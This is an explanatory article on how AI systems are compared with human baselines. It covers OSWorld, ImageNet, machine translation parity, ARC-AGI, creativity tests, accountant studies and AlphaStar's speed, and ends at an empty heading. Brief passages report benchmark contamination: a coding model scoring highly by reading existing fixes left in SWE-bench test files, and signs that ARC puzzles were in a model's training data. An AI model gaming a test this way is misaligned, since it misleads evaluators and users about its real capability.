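# Comparing AI systems with people: why performance and harm are hard to measure on a human scale

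## What it means to compare an AI system with people

People often describe AI systems by comparing them with humans, saying for example that a program translates as well as a professional or drives more safely than a motorist. Developers use such comparisons to announce progress, and customers and governments use them to judge whether a system is useful or dangerous. Each comparison needs a human baseline, which is people's measured result on the task or outcome being compared. Many also use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

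On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a 75.0% success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, repeated the comparison the same day.

The human score comes from an older version of the test than the model's score. *OSWorld* (2024) introduced the original benchmark of 369 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. It tested computer science students who had basic software skills but had never seen the tasks or the programs (the paper's section on human performance doesn't give the number of students). They took a median of 112 seconds per task and completed 72.36% correctly. In July 2025 the group that maintains the test repaired about 300 reported faults, including ambiguous instructions and scoring rules that rejected valid solutions.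 XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which announced the repairs, still used the human estimate from the original study. The students might well score higher on the repaired tasks, which are the ones the model was tested on.

How the model did the work also matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, went through the tasks one by one and found that about 15% need only typed commands, and that in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. It also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. Image settings can affect the score too. According to an asterisked note in OpenAI's own results table, an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, went from 64.7% to 74.0% with a new setting that preserves the original resolution of images. That gain of 9.3 percentage points is larger than the newer model's margin over the students, which is 2.6 points, or nine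 to ten tasks out of roughly 360.

GPT-5.4 may still be much better than a student at these chores, but the announcement does not contain enough information to tell.

### Terms

The students were baseliners, people whom evaluators recruit to do a test's tasks in order to measure the human baseline. Capability means what a system can do at some kind of task under stated conditions. A benchmark score is evidence of capability, but it can be poor evidence.

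Harm is harder to define. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) require a direct link between the AI's behaviour and the harm, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without that behaviour. A harmful system does not meet this test just because it contains AI. They separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, which a third party can verify, from intangible harm, such as psychological distress, about which reasonable people disagree. They also distinguish harm that definitely happened from harm that had a reasonable chance of happening. Risk concerns harm that may happen, and combines its likelihood with its severity. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or files edited.

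### Three questions that often run together

"Surpassing human performance" can suggest that an AI system does a task as well as people, that it can replace their work, or that using it is no more harmful than relying on them. These claims need separate evidence.

The narrowest question is whether the system does the task as well as people do. A benchmark with a good human baseline can settle this question, but only for the tasks it includes.

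Replacing people's work involves much more than completing benchmark tasks. Epoch AI judged that a typical OSWorld task, such as adding page numbers to a document, is a small part of a larger activity. Someone still has to decide that the document needs page numbers and check the result, and an employer would want to know the total cost. The 108 tasks in a harder successor are closer to whole pieces of work, and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Replacement is also only one possible use of an AI system. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want evaluators to ask how much more people achieve when they work with one. This cannot be inferred from the system's score when it works alone. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that raising a system's standalone accuracy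 can make a human–AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict what a highly complex model will do.

Harm depends on how often a system fails and on what happens when it does. Two systems that each fail a quarter of their tasks have the same success rate, even if one fails by stopping and reporting the problem and the other by deleting the wrong folder. OSWorld scores only the final state of the machine, so a program could pass a task after doing some damage along the way that the scoring rule does not check. A more capable system can also cause more total harm than a weaker one because people trust it with more work.

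### Six things to fix

The argument for demanding more detail is easiest to follow with the comparison written out. A claim that a system does better than people, over a set of tasks, is a claim that this difference is positive:

$$D=\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-h_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the system's result on task $i$, $h_i$ is the people's result on the same task, and $w_i$ is the weight of that task in the total. (For errors or injuries, where less is better, the sign flips.)

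The baseline $h_i$ is an average over some group of people, and people differ, so the claim has no definite meaning until someone names the *reference population*, the group that the baseline represents. Office workers who use spreadsheets all day would probably do better than students who had never opened the program.

Both $a_i$ and $h_i$ also depend on *conditions* such as the time allowed, the tools, the practice beforehand and the reward for trying hard. One such condition for an AI system is the image setting that raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by nine points.

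Subtracting one result from the other then requires a common *unit*, and the unit has to capture what the claim is about. A success rate counts a chore done in two minutes and the same chore done in twenty as equal, which is why *OSWorld-Human* (2025) adds a record of the steps people take on all 369 tasks, as a yardstick for efficiency. (Some evaluators make human working time itself the unit, and report a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate.)

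For harm, $a_i$ and $h_i$ start out as counts, which grow with activity, so each must be divided by its *exposure*, the amount of activity behind it. Five ruined files in a million is a better record than two in a thousand. Hoffmann and Frase report that two public collections of AI incidents both show a steep rise but differ substantially in their totals, probably because they define and collect incidents differently. Even a perfect count would not show how much of the rise came from wider use.

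The weights $w_i$ are the *way of adding cases up*, and changing them can reverse a ranking. In the 2024 OSWorld results, two models that are now long outdated, GPT-4V and GPT-4o, were given screenshots plus a text description of the screen. GPT-4V beat GPT-4o by 12.2% to 11.2% when every task counted equally, but GPT-4o wins by 16.4% to 14.2% if each of the five software categories counts equally.

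To measure the effects of using an AI system, we have to compare it with the *alternative without AI*, which is what would have happened if the system had not been used. That alternative may not involve a person doing the same task. For example, if a user would have found the same bad medical advice through a search engine, a chatbot that repeats it has added little harm.

If any relevant item in this list is left open, someone may be able to change the sign of $D$ by choosing differently, even though the system hasn't changed. This is a reason to call the comparison invalid, but that rule is slightly too strict, because sometimes every reasonable choice gives the same verdict. For example, a chess engine that beats every living player can be compared with people without specifying a reference population. Exposure is also not an issue in a single test of performance. But the choices matter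 a great deal when the margin is small, as with GPT-5.4 and the students.

### Two historical cases

Newer systems have long since overtaken those in both cases, but the cases are useful because the original papers give enough detail to see where the human number came from.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Starting in 2010, an annual contest tested programs on a part of it with 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each image, and its answer counted as wrong if the official label was not among them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compared programs with two human annotators. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from failing to spot the right category in the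 list. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 6.8% of the first annotator's images wrong and 5.8% of the second's, so it did worse than the first annotator and better than the second. Both annotators labelled 204 of the same images. They were both wrong on 2.4% of these, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a program with 4.94% error, compared with the human figure of 5.1%. To its authors' knowledge, this was the first published instance of surpassing humans on this challenge. The margin was 0.16 points, but a human error rate measured on 1,500 images has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, and this one describes a single annotator. The paper also warned that the result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. By 2017 the winning error was down to 2.25%, well below that annotator's rate on this test. The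 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human".

ImageNet's labels have since come into doubt as well. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images and judged that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that a third of the images deserved more than one label. The two annotators had worked on a separate set of test images, and the 2014 paper estimated that only about 0.3% of those were mislabelled, so the 12% figure can't be applied directly to their results. Still, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point is hard to interpret when careful people disagree this much about the correct labels.

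In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced that a Microsoft system had reached parity with professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. The result depended on what the judges saw. These bilingual crowd workers scored individual sentences from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring version of the system averaged 69.0, against 68.5 for translations that Microsoft had commissioned. Another human translation, originally published with the test, averaged only 62.1, significantly below the machine. Hassan and colleagues knew that this older translation contained errors, but the gap between the two human translations shows how much the human standard depended on whose work they used. Their definition also makes parity easier to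 reach with fewer or less attentive judges, because differences are then harder to detect. They guarded against this by collecting at least 1,827 ratings per system and including deliberately spoiled sentences to catch careless workers. They did not claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text.

Later that year Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the same translations by asking professional translators to choose the better of two versions. The translators had no significant preference about accuracy when they saw single sentences beside the Chinese source, much as Hassan and colleagues had found. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human version in 104 of the 178 comparisons that were not ties. The share of all comparisons, including ties, that favoured the machine fell from 50% for single sentences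 to 37% for whole articles. In one article, the human translator rendered the name of a phone app the same way throughout, while the machine rendered it three different ways, an inconsistency nobody could notice from a single sentence.

Läubli and colleagues said that their study was not a direct replication and that their result did not imply an error by either team. The experiment was also small, with four translators judging accuracy and four judging fluency, and the judges agreed with one another only modestly. But the switch from crowd workers to professionals cannot explain the difference between the results for sentences and for documents, because the same kind of judge answered the same question about both within one experiment. The professionals also preferred the human translation for fluency even when they judged single sentences. The parity claim held when crowd workers scored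 isolated sentences for meaning, but people read news as whole articles.

### Why not give up the comparison?

*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument for comparing AI systems with people rather than reporting only what the systems do, which is that researchers, users and policymakers need human baselines to interpret test results. This seems right. A score of 75% on OSWorld means almost nothing to someone who has never seen the tasks, and learning that novice students managed 72% gives them at least some idea of how hard the tasks are. However, Wei and colleagues also reviewed more than a hundred existing human baselines and found enough shortcomings to include a checklist with their argument.

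Kulveit and colleagues have a different worry, which better baselines would not address. They argue that if every test aims at beating people, developers will build substitutes for workers instead of tools that make workers better. They too would keep standalone tests, which they regard as essential for driverless cars, but they object to the field treating whether AI can replace a person as the only question worth asking.

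Fuller reporting is one way to improve comparisons between AI systems and people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

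## Which people: choosing the reference population

Whether an AI system performs at "human level" depends on which people it is compared with. In an invented example, a system gets 70% right on a test of 200 true-or-false questions about tax law. Adults chosen at random average 55%, slightly better than guessing, while practising accountants average 70% and the country's leading tax lawyer gets 96%. The system therefore does better than the average adult, as well as the average accountant and much worse than the leading lawyer.

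An AI system can also be compared with a group of people. If accountants' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five will score about 82% on average. Five accountants could also vote on each question. If each has a 70% chance of answering correctly and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time.

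| Reference population | Human score | The system's 70% is |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 55% | above human level |
| Typical accountant | 70% | at human level |
| Best of five accountants | 82% | below human level |
| Majority vote of five accountants | 84% | below human level |
| Top expert | 96% | below human level |

The best score in a group rises with the size of the group. The best of 12 accountants would score about 86% and the best of 100 about 95%, even though accountants in general know no more tax law. When an evaluator compares a system with the best human in a study, the standard therefore depends partly on how many people the evaluator hired. The gain from voting depends on whether people make different mistakes. If all five accountants learned the same wrong rule, a vote won't correct it.

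Some evaluators pool answers more loosely, counting a question as solved by humans if at least one person got it right. Five accountants would score 99.8% under that rule, but five people tossing coins would score 97%, because the rule doesn't require anyone to know which of the five answers is correct.

The right reference population depends on what the comparison is for. An accounting firm considering using an AI system to prepare its clients' tax returns should compare it with the accountants who prepare them now, plus whoever checks their work. Someone who can't afford an accountant would fill in the form alone, so for that person the average adult is a better comparison. The leading tax lawyer is the relevant comparison if the claim is that the system knows more than any human.

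### What evaluators report about their baseliners

Evaluators often don't say which people they are comparing AI with. Wei and colleagues drew a checklist from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, and applied it to 115 human baselines from tests of large general-purpose models. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance.

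*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, including Wei, 2026) summarises the faults that the review documented. Evaluators used small samples, or whoever was easy to recruit. They gave people and models different questions, and they didn't report how uncertain the results were.

Each of these faults could make the comparison in the tax example misleading. An average over five accountants has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so even if the system ties with them at 70%, it could be several points better or worse than accountants in general. If all five work for a firm that specialises in tax, they will make the system look worse than five accountants chosen at random would. And if they answered only 50 of the 200 questions, those 50 might have been the easy ones.

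*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to justify briefly any summary of the human results that uses neither the mean nor the measure used for the model. Without such a rule, a developer could compare a model's best attempt with an average person, or a model's average with the best person, and few readers would notice.

### ARC-AGI: the average tester and "at least two people"

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, gave candidate puzzles for the second version to 407 people, who solved 62% of the 13,405 test grids they attempted. The paper reports a success rate of 66% without the puzzles that proved too hard, or 75% when averaged puzzle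 by puzzle. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the average human score as 60%.

Chollet and colleagues also state that at least two people solved every puzzle, which makes 100% sound like the human score. They ensured this by dropping any puzzle with fewer than two solvers. About nine or ten people attempted each candidate on average, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A puzzle that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of finding at least two solvers among ten people, so the final set may well include some puzzles that most people couldn't solve. The rule is meant to show that people can solve each puzzle, and it does, but it doesn't show that any one person could solve them all. A program that scored 70% would beat the average tester by Epoch AI's figure, but it would score below the puzzle-by-puzzle average and 30 points below the 100% attributed to humans.

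Results on the first version of the test varied even more with the people who took it. Two people scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that together they solved every one. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited online tried each public puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. But the average online worker scored only 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Chollet and colleagues note that the public evaluation puzzles have generally turned out to be easier than the private ones, so puzzle difficulty can't explain why these workers did so much worse than the two testers.

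In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on another set of these puzzles, or 88% with far more computing power. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first time a model passed "the nominal human baseline". Both scores were above the average online worker's and below the two testers'.

### Skill and pay

The gap between the two testers and the online workers could reflect skill, effort or both. Chollet and colleagues note that earlier studies of the puzzles differed in participants' motivation, time limits and the design of the test software, among other things. To measure a baseline for ARC-AGI-2 under consistent conditions, they had people work on computers in a conference room. ARC Prize recruited these testers from the general public in San Diego, a broader group than AI researchers but limited to one American city.

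Each tester got $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. The bonus was a reason to try hard. It was also a reason to abandon a difficult puzzle and look for an easier one, since the clock was running. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle that lasted more than five seconds as an attempt, so a tester who glanced at a hard one and moved on lowered the average. The same people might have scored higher with a fixed set of puzzles and no clock. Everyone was on the same bonus, so the data can't show how much the money mattered. (Pay and skill also matter when evaluators time people instead of scoring them, as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, does.)

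The researchers found no clear relationship between success and the testers' occupation, programming ability or experience with puzzles. They take this as a sign that the test measures general problem-solving rather than specialised skill. That may be right, but the testers rated their own experience, which people don't always judge well. The testers did differ considerably in speed and accuracy, for reasons the questionnaire didn't capture.

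### A test of creativity with 100,000 people

With a large enough sample, evaluators can report where a system falls in the whole range of human scores. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words as different from each other as possible. Software scores each list by the average distance in meaning between its words.

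GPT-4 beat the average person. However, the top half, quarter and tenth of people each averaged higher than any of the models the researchers listed, which were released between January 2023 and June 2025.

The result for the top half is easy to overinterpret. The researchers chose the top half using the same scores that they then compared with the models, so it includes some people who scored well by luck and would do worse on a second try. Each model's figure, by contrast, was an average over 500 responses, good and bad. The average of the top half of a bell curve also lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model at the 77th percentile would score below the average for "the more creative half" of humanity while outscoring more than half of the people in it.

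Percentiles also depend on which people are sampled. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 averaged 85.6, better than 72% of people, when they raised its temperature, which makes its word choice more random. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the same task. They had the model always choose the most likely next word, but this probably doesn't explain the higher figure, since Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that less randomness lowered GPT-4's score. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, scored the lists differently, or compared GPT-4 with different people.

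Another sample suggests that the choice of people can matter a lot. The human participants in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative than humans on divergent thinking tasks* averaged 76.95, with a standard deviation of 6.13. If their scores followed a bell curve and the scoring was the same, a score of 85.6 would be at about the 92nd percentile in this group, rather than the 72nd.

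A better sample would still leave some doubt about this test. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that the test mainly captures novelty, which is only one part of creativity.

The AI side of a comparison can be as vague as the human side. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that test language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The median paper used models well behind the best ones available at the time.

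### Twelve accountants

The people in the ARC and creativity studies did tasks that nobody does for a living. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a test on professional work. Barton works for Mercor, which recruits experts and sells data that they produce. Mercor benefits commercially if AI developers want more tests written and taken by experts.

Twelve accountants worked through four simplified versions of the month-end close, in which an accountant finalises a company's books for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Their scores averaged about 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%. Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in less than ten minutes.

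Opus 5 beat both the average accountant and the best one in the study, so the choice between those standards makes no difference for it. The choice did matter for earlier models. OpenAI's o3 passed the human average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%, far above the average but below the best human results. The date when AI reached "human level" on these tasks therefore depends on which accountant is the standard.

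Barton calls the participants junior accountants, but all of them were licensed CPAs (certified public accountants, the main American qualification), with an average of about five and a half years of experience. The label matters because the people who wrote the tasks had expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants did better than expected for juniors but much worse than expected for mid-level accountants. Only twelve people took part and their scores varied widely, so another twelve could easily have averaged ten points higher or lower.

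The low scores are also partly due to the tasks, which were originally designed to stump AI models. They were full of requirements that are easy to miss, and one overlooked number could ruin a result. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. At work they would normally have both, so what a client gets from an accounting firm is closer to a pooled answer than to one person's work on a test. Barton thinks the traps in the tasks are realistic, but doesn't claim the results show that accountants can be replaced, since the study left out work such as talking to clients.

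### A standard sample of adults

One remedy is for everyone to use the same reference population. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability, but they leave out children and people with less schooling because real-world work relies on knowledge and skills that usually develop fully only in adulthood and with the help of formal education.

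These adults and the AI system would take the same tests of ten mental faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, the evaluator would report the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, in the researchers' view, and is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring it to match the highest human score instead, but it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum. (As the tax example shows, a maximum also depends on how many people take the test.)

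Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of whole people. Someone below the median on nine faculties but brilliant at the tenth would still beat the system at the tenth. Calling such a system average would also be wrong, because few people are above the median on everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share is higher, but it must still be well under half. So far this is only a proposal, and Burnell and colleagues present profiles only of hypothetical systems.

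### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues take everyone alive as their reference population. They would rate each question by how rare it is for a person to be able to answer it:

$$L=-\log_B(p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the world's population who would answer correctly, and $B$ is the base, which sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With $B=10$, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, and one that half of all people can answer is at about level 0.3. A question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one in a hundred is level 2, and one in a thousand is level 3. About 80,000 people could answer a question at level 5. The aim is to describe an AI system by the level it can reach in each kind of ability, so that its result no longer depends on how many easy questions a benchmark contains.

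This standard is lower than Burnell and colleagues' in one important way, because the world's population includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this population may be easier for AI to match than a sample of educated, healthy adults.

Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate how such a sample would score. They start with questions for which they know some group's success rate. In one example, from the PISA tests that 15-year-olds take in dozens of countries, 19% of pupils could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers give the model the question, the success rate and a description of the pupils, then ask it to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would succeed, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting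 and health.

The estimates have a large effect on the scale. An existing set of rubrics grades questions from 0 to 5 on each ability, on the rough assumption that success at each level is ten times rarer than at the level below. When Romero and colleagues compared these levels with the language models' estimates, success became about 32 times rarer with each level for volume (how long a task takes a competent person), but only about 1.3 times rarer for spatial reasoning. Going up two levels would make success about a thousand times rarer for volume, but only about 1.6 times rarer for spatial reasoning. If these figures are right, a "level 3" in one ability can't be compared with a "level 3" in another without rescaling.

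In a test of the method, five language models were given the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and estimated the success rate of the full sample, which was known. This worked well on ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions. The typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup. The method worked poorly on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for schoolchildren, where making no adjustment would have been better on the whole. The typical error was 12 to 16 points, compared with 12.9 for no adjustment. The models' estimates also tracked which questions were harder less closely, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.83 for no adjustment.

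The TIMSS results also varied by country. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of mostly Western countries that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see it as a good sign that the method fails predictably, as cultural distance grows. But most people live outside the countries where it works, which is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the world.

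Using language models to build the scale that will measure language models is also somewhat odd. Romero and colleagues deny that their approach is circular, arguing that we could choose the average human foot as a unit of length and then use it to measure both feet and other objects. This is a good defence of using human performance as the unit, but nobody has measured that performance for most of the world.

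The checks on ICAR and TIMSS can't settle this, because they only covered estimates about people who had taken the test. The five models disagreed widely when they estimated the world's success rate on a small set of TIMSS questions. DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. The larger gap could be right, because the world's population may do much worse than schoolchildren who have just studied the material. But there are no worldwide results to show which of the models is closer.

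## The same task under the same conditions

After choosing the right people, evaluators still have to decide how those people and the AI system should take the test. If the accountants in the tax example have to answer from memory while the system can search the tax code, a win for the system may show only that it helps to look things up. If someone explains a badly worded question to the accountants but not to the system, a loss for the system is little evidence of how well it can apply tax law.

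### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish *competence*, what a person or system can do, from *performance*, what it does in a particular test. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) gives the examples of a student who knows the material but fails an exam because of nerves, and another who passes by cheating.

Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should treat machines the way developmental psychologists treat babies. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. Their clumsy hands hide this, because they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for limits like these, so that neither side's result depends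 on them.

In one of his examples, programs trained on ImageNet confidently label images of visual noise as familiar objects, such as calling a pattern of black, white and grey bars a "crossword puzzle". The programs had to choose one of ImageNet's labels, so they couldn't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". No person would call the pattern a crossword puzzle unprompted, and some researchers took such errors as a sign that machine vision is nothing like ours. Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, offering them "crossword puzzle" alongside labels such as "bagel" and "starfish", and people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. The result is modest, since people could agree fairly often and still see the images quite differently, but it does mean that the answer format had exaggerated the difference.

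A fair test can also confirm a difference. In another study that Firestone discusses, nine image-recognition networks of the time did little better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The networks and the people chose between the same two answers, and sharper eyesight didn't explain the people's success.

Identical conditions aren't always fair, and Firestone recommends giving each side a different version of the task when using the same version would give misleading results. Researchers who study learning from rewards give money to adults and water to rats, because money doesn't reward a rat. In some AI tests, a language model receives a picture puzzle as a list of numbers, one for the colour of each cell. Giving people the same list would make the conditions identical, but they would do terribly for reasons unrelated to the puzzle.

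### How a test can underrate a machine

Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, which means judging language models by human standards without a good reason. In the first, *auxiliary oversight*, an evaluator overlooks the possibility that a model failed for some reason other than lacking the ability being tested. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen later gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

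The second bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks real ability if it reaches its answers differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model which has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition, whether or not people use the same method. Having merely memorised many sums would count against its competence.

When a model fails a test, its defenders can always suggest another obstacle that might have caused the failure. The suggestion is only useful if someone removes the obstacle and repeats the test, as Lampinen did. Even then, people may disagree about what the task includes. Webb and colleagues reported that language models could solve analogies between strings of letters as well as the average person. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the puzzles used a reordered alphabet, and concluded that the models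 lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. If a model succeeds with that tool, we know that counting was the obstacle. But whether someone who can't keep count can reason by analogy depends partly on what we mean by "analogy".

Comparisons can also overstate human abilities. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner accuses critics of comparing machines with an idealised human, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". He disputes the claim, often made by critics, that people can learn from a single example while neural networks need millions. He argues that a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets more than 6,000 views of it, because human vision takes in at least 10 to 12 images per second, and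 that the brain replays experiences during sleep. He thinks tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count.

This argument works better for toys than for Go. By Buckner's own figures, the program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Replay in Lee's sleep would have to multiply his experience by about 2,000 to close that gap.

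### How a test can overrate a machine

The opposite worry is that a system may get a high score from memorised answers or shortcuts. ARC Prize believes this has happened with the first two versions of its puzzle test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could cause this without seeing the private puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically and trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the practice puzzles may cover so many of the possibilities that the private puzzles contain little that is new.

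The paper's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct numbers for those colours. This is strong evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained from them or whether the developer included them deliberately.

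Sometimes the test contains the answers. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the test files included each project's later history, and the model had read the existing fixes there. A human programmer could have done the same with those files, so testing people under identical conditions wouldn't have fixed the problem.

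### AlphaStar and the speed of play

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won all five games against each of two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa. StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight simultaneously. A player who controls individual units well enough can defeat a larger army. The usual measure of speed is actions per minute. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed and claimed it was similar to a human's.

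Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked AlphaStar's speed against recordings of the games. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower on average, with 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270. It was also slower in its fastest five seconds, when it acted at a rate of 495 actions per minute, compared with 615 for MaNa.

MaNa hit his peak action rate early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving them any orders. AlphaStar hit its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, directing units one by one with perfect accuracy. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found that the players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat. He couldn't confidently say that any of them exceeded 400 to 450 once he excluded filler and commands unrelated to the fighting.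 AlphaStar went above 400 in combat 14 times in its games against MaNa, and it never won one of those games with a peak much below 500.

Average actions per minute over the whole game can't show this, because a pointless keystroke counts the same as a decisive one. When Korzekwa padded his own play with useless commands, his average rose from 50 to 130, and he thought he played about as well as before.

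AlphaStar had another advantage in those ten games because it received information about the whole map at once, except for what the game hides from both players. A human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to use actions to move the camera. In January 2019 MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that also had to move a camera.

Besides adding the camera, DeepMind had given the new version only half as much training as the versions that had beaten MaNa. Versions with that little training had lost 94% of their games against those stronger ones, even without a camera to manage. MaNa also found a tactic that the program couldn't handle, and the earlier versions may have had the same undiscovered weakness. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the shorter training both mattered more than this weakness, but one game isn't enough to separate the three explanations.

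A fair speed limit for AlphaStar is hard to set. A cap of 600 actions per minute would match the fastest human bursts, but those consist largely of repeated or unnecessary keystrokes. A cap at the fastest human rate in combat would make more sense, but Korzekwa couldn't determine that rate, because players also give orders to their factories during battles and the two kinds of command are hard to separate. He also considered a cap of 215, the slowest combat peak with which a professional had won. That speed is clearly not superhuman, but many professionals exceed it. Under any of these caps, AlphaStar would also keep the advantage of never misclicking.

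There is also an argument against having a cap. MaNa's 615 shows that human fingers can move fast enough. People in a battle are probably limited by the time they take to decide what to do, and deciding quickly is a large part of being good at StarCraft. Korzekwa answers that we already knew computers were fast, and that the interesting question is whether they make better decisions. I think both sides are right about different questions, since a match without a cap tests who wins at StarCraft and a strict cap brings it closer to testing strategy.

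DeepMind later consulted professional players and put a slower version of AlphaStar, which also had to use a camera, on the public European ladder. In the recordings Korzekwa looked at, it peaked at about 380 actions per minute, outside combat. It was good enough for the Grandmaster rank, reserved for the top 200 players in a region, but he estimated that it wouldn't have been the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

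### Time and number of attempts

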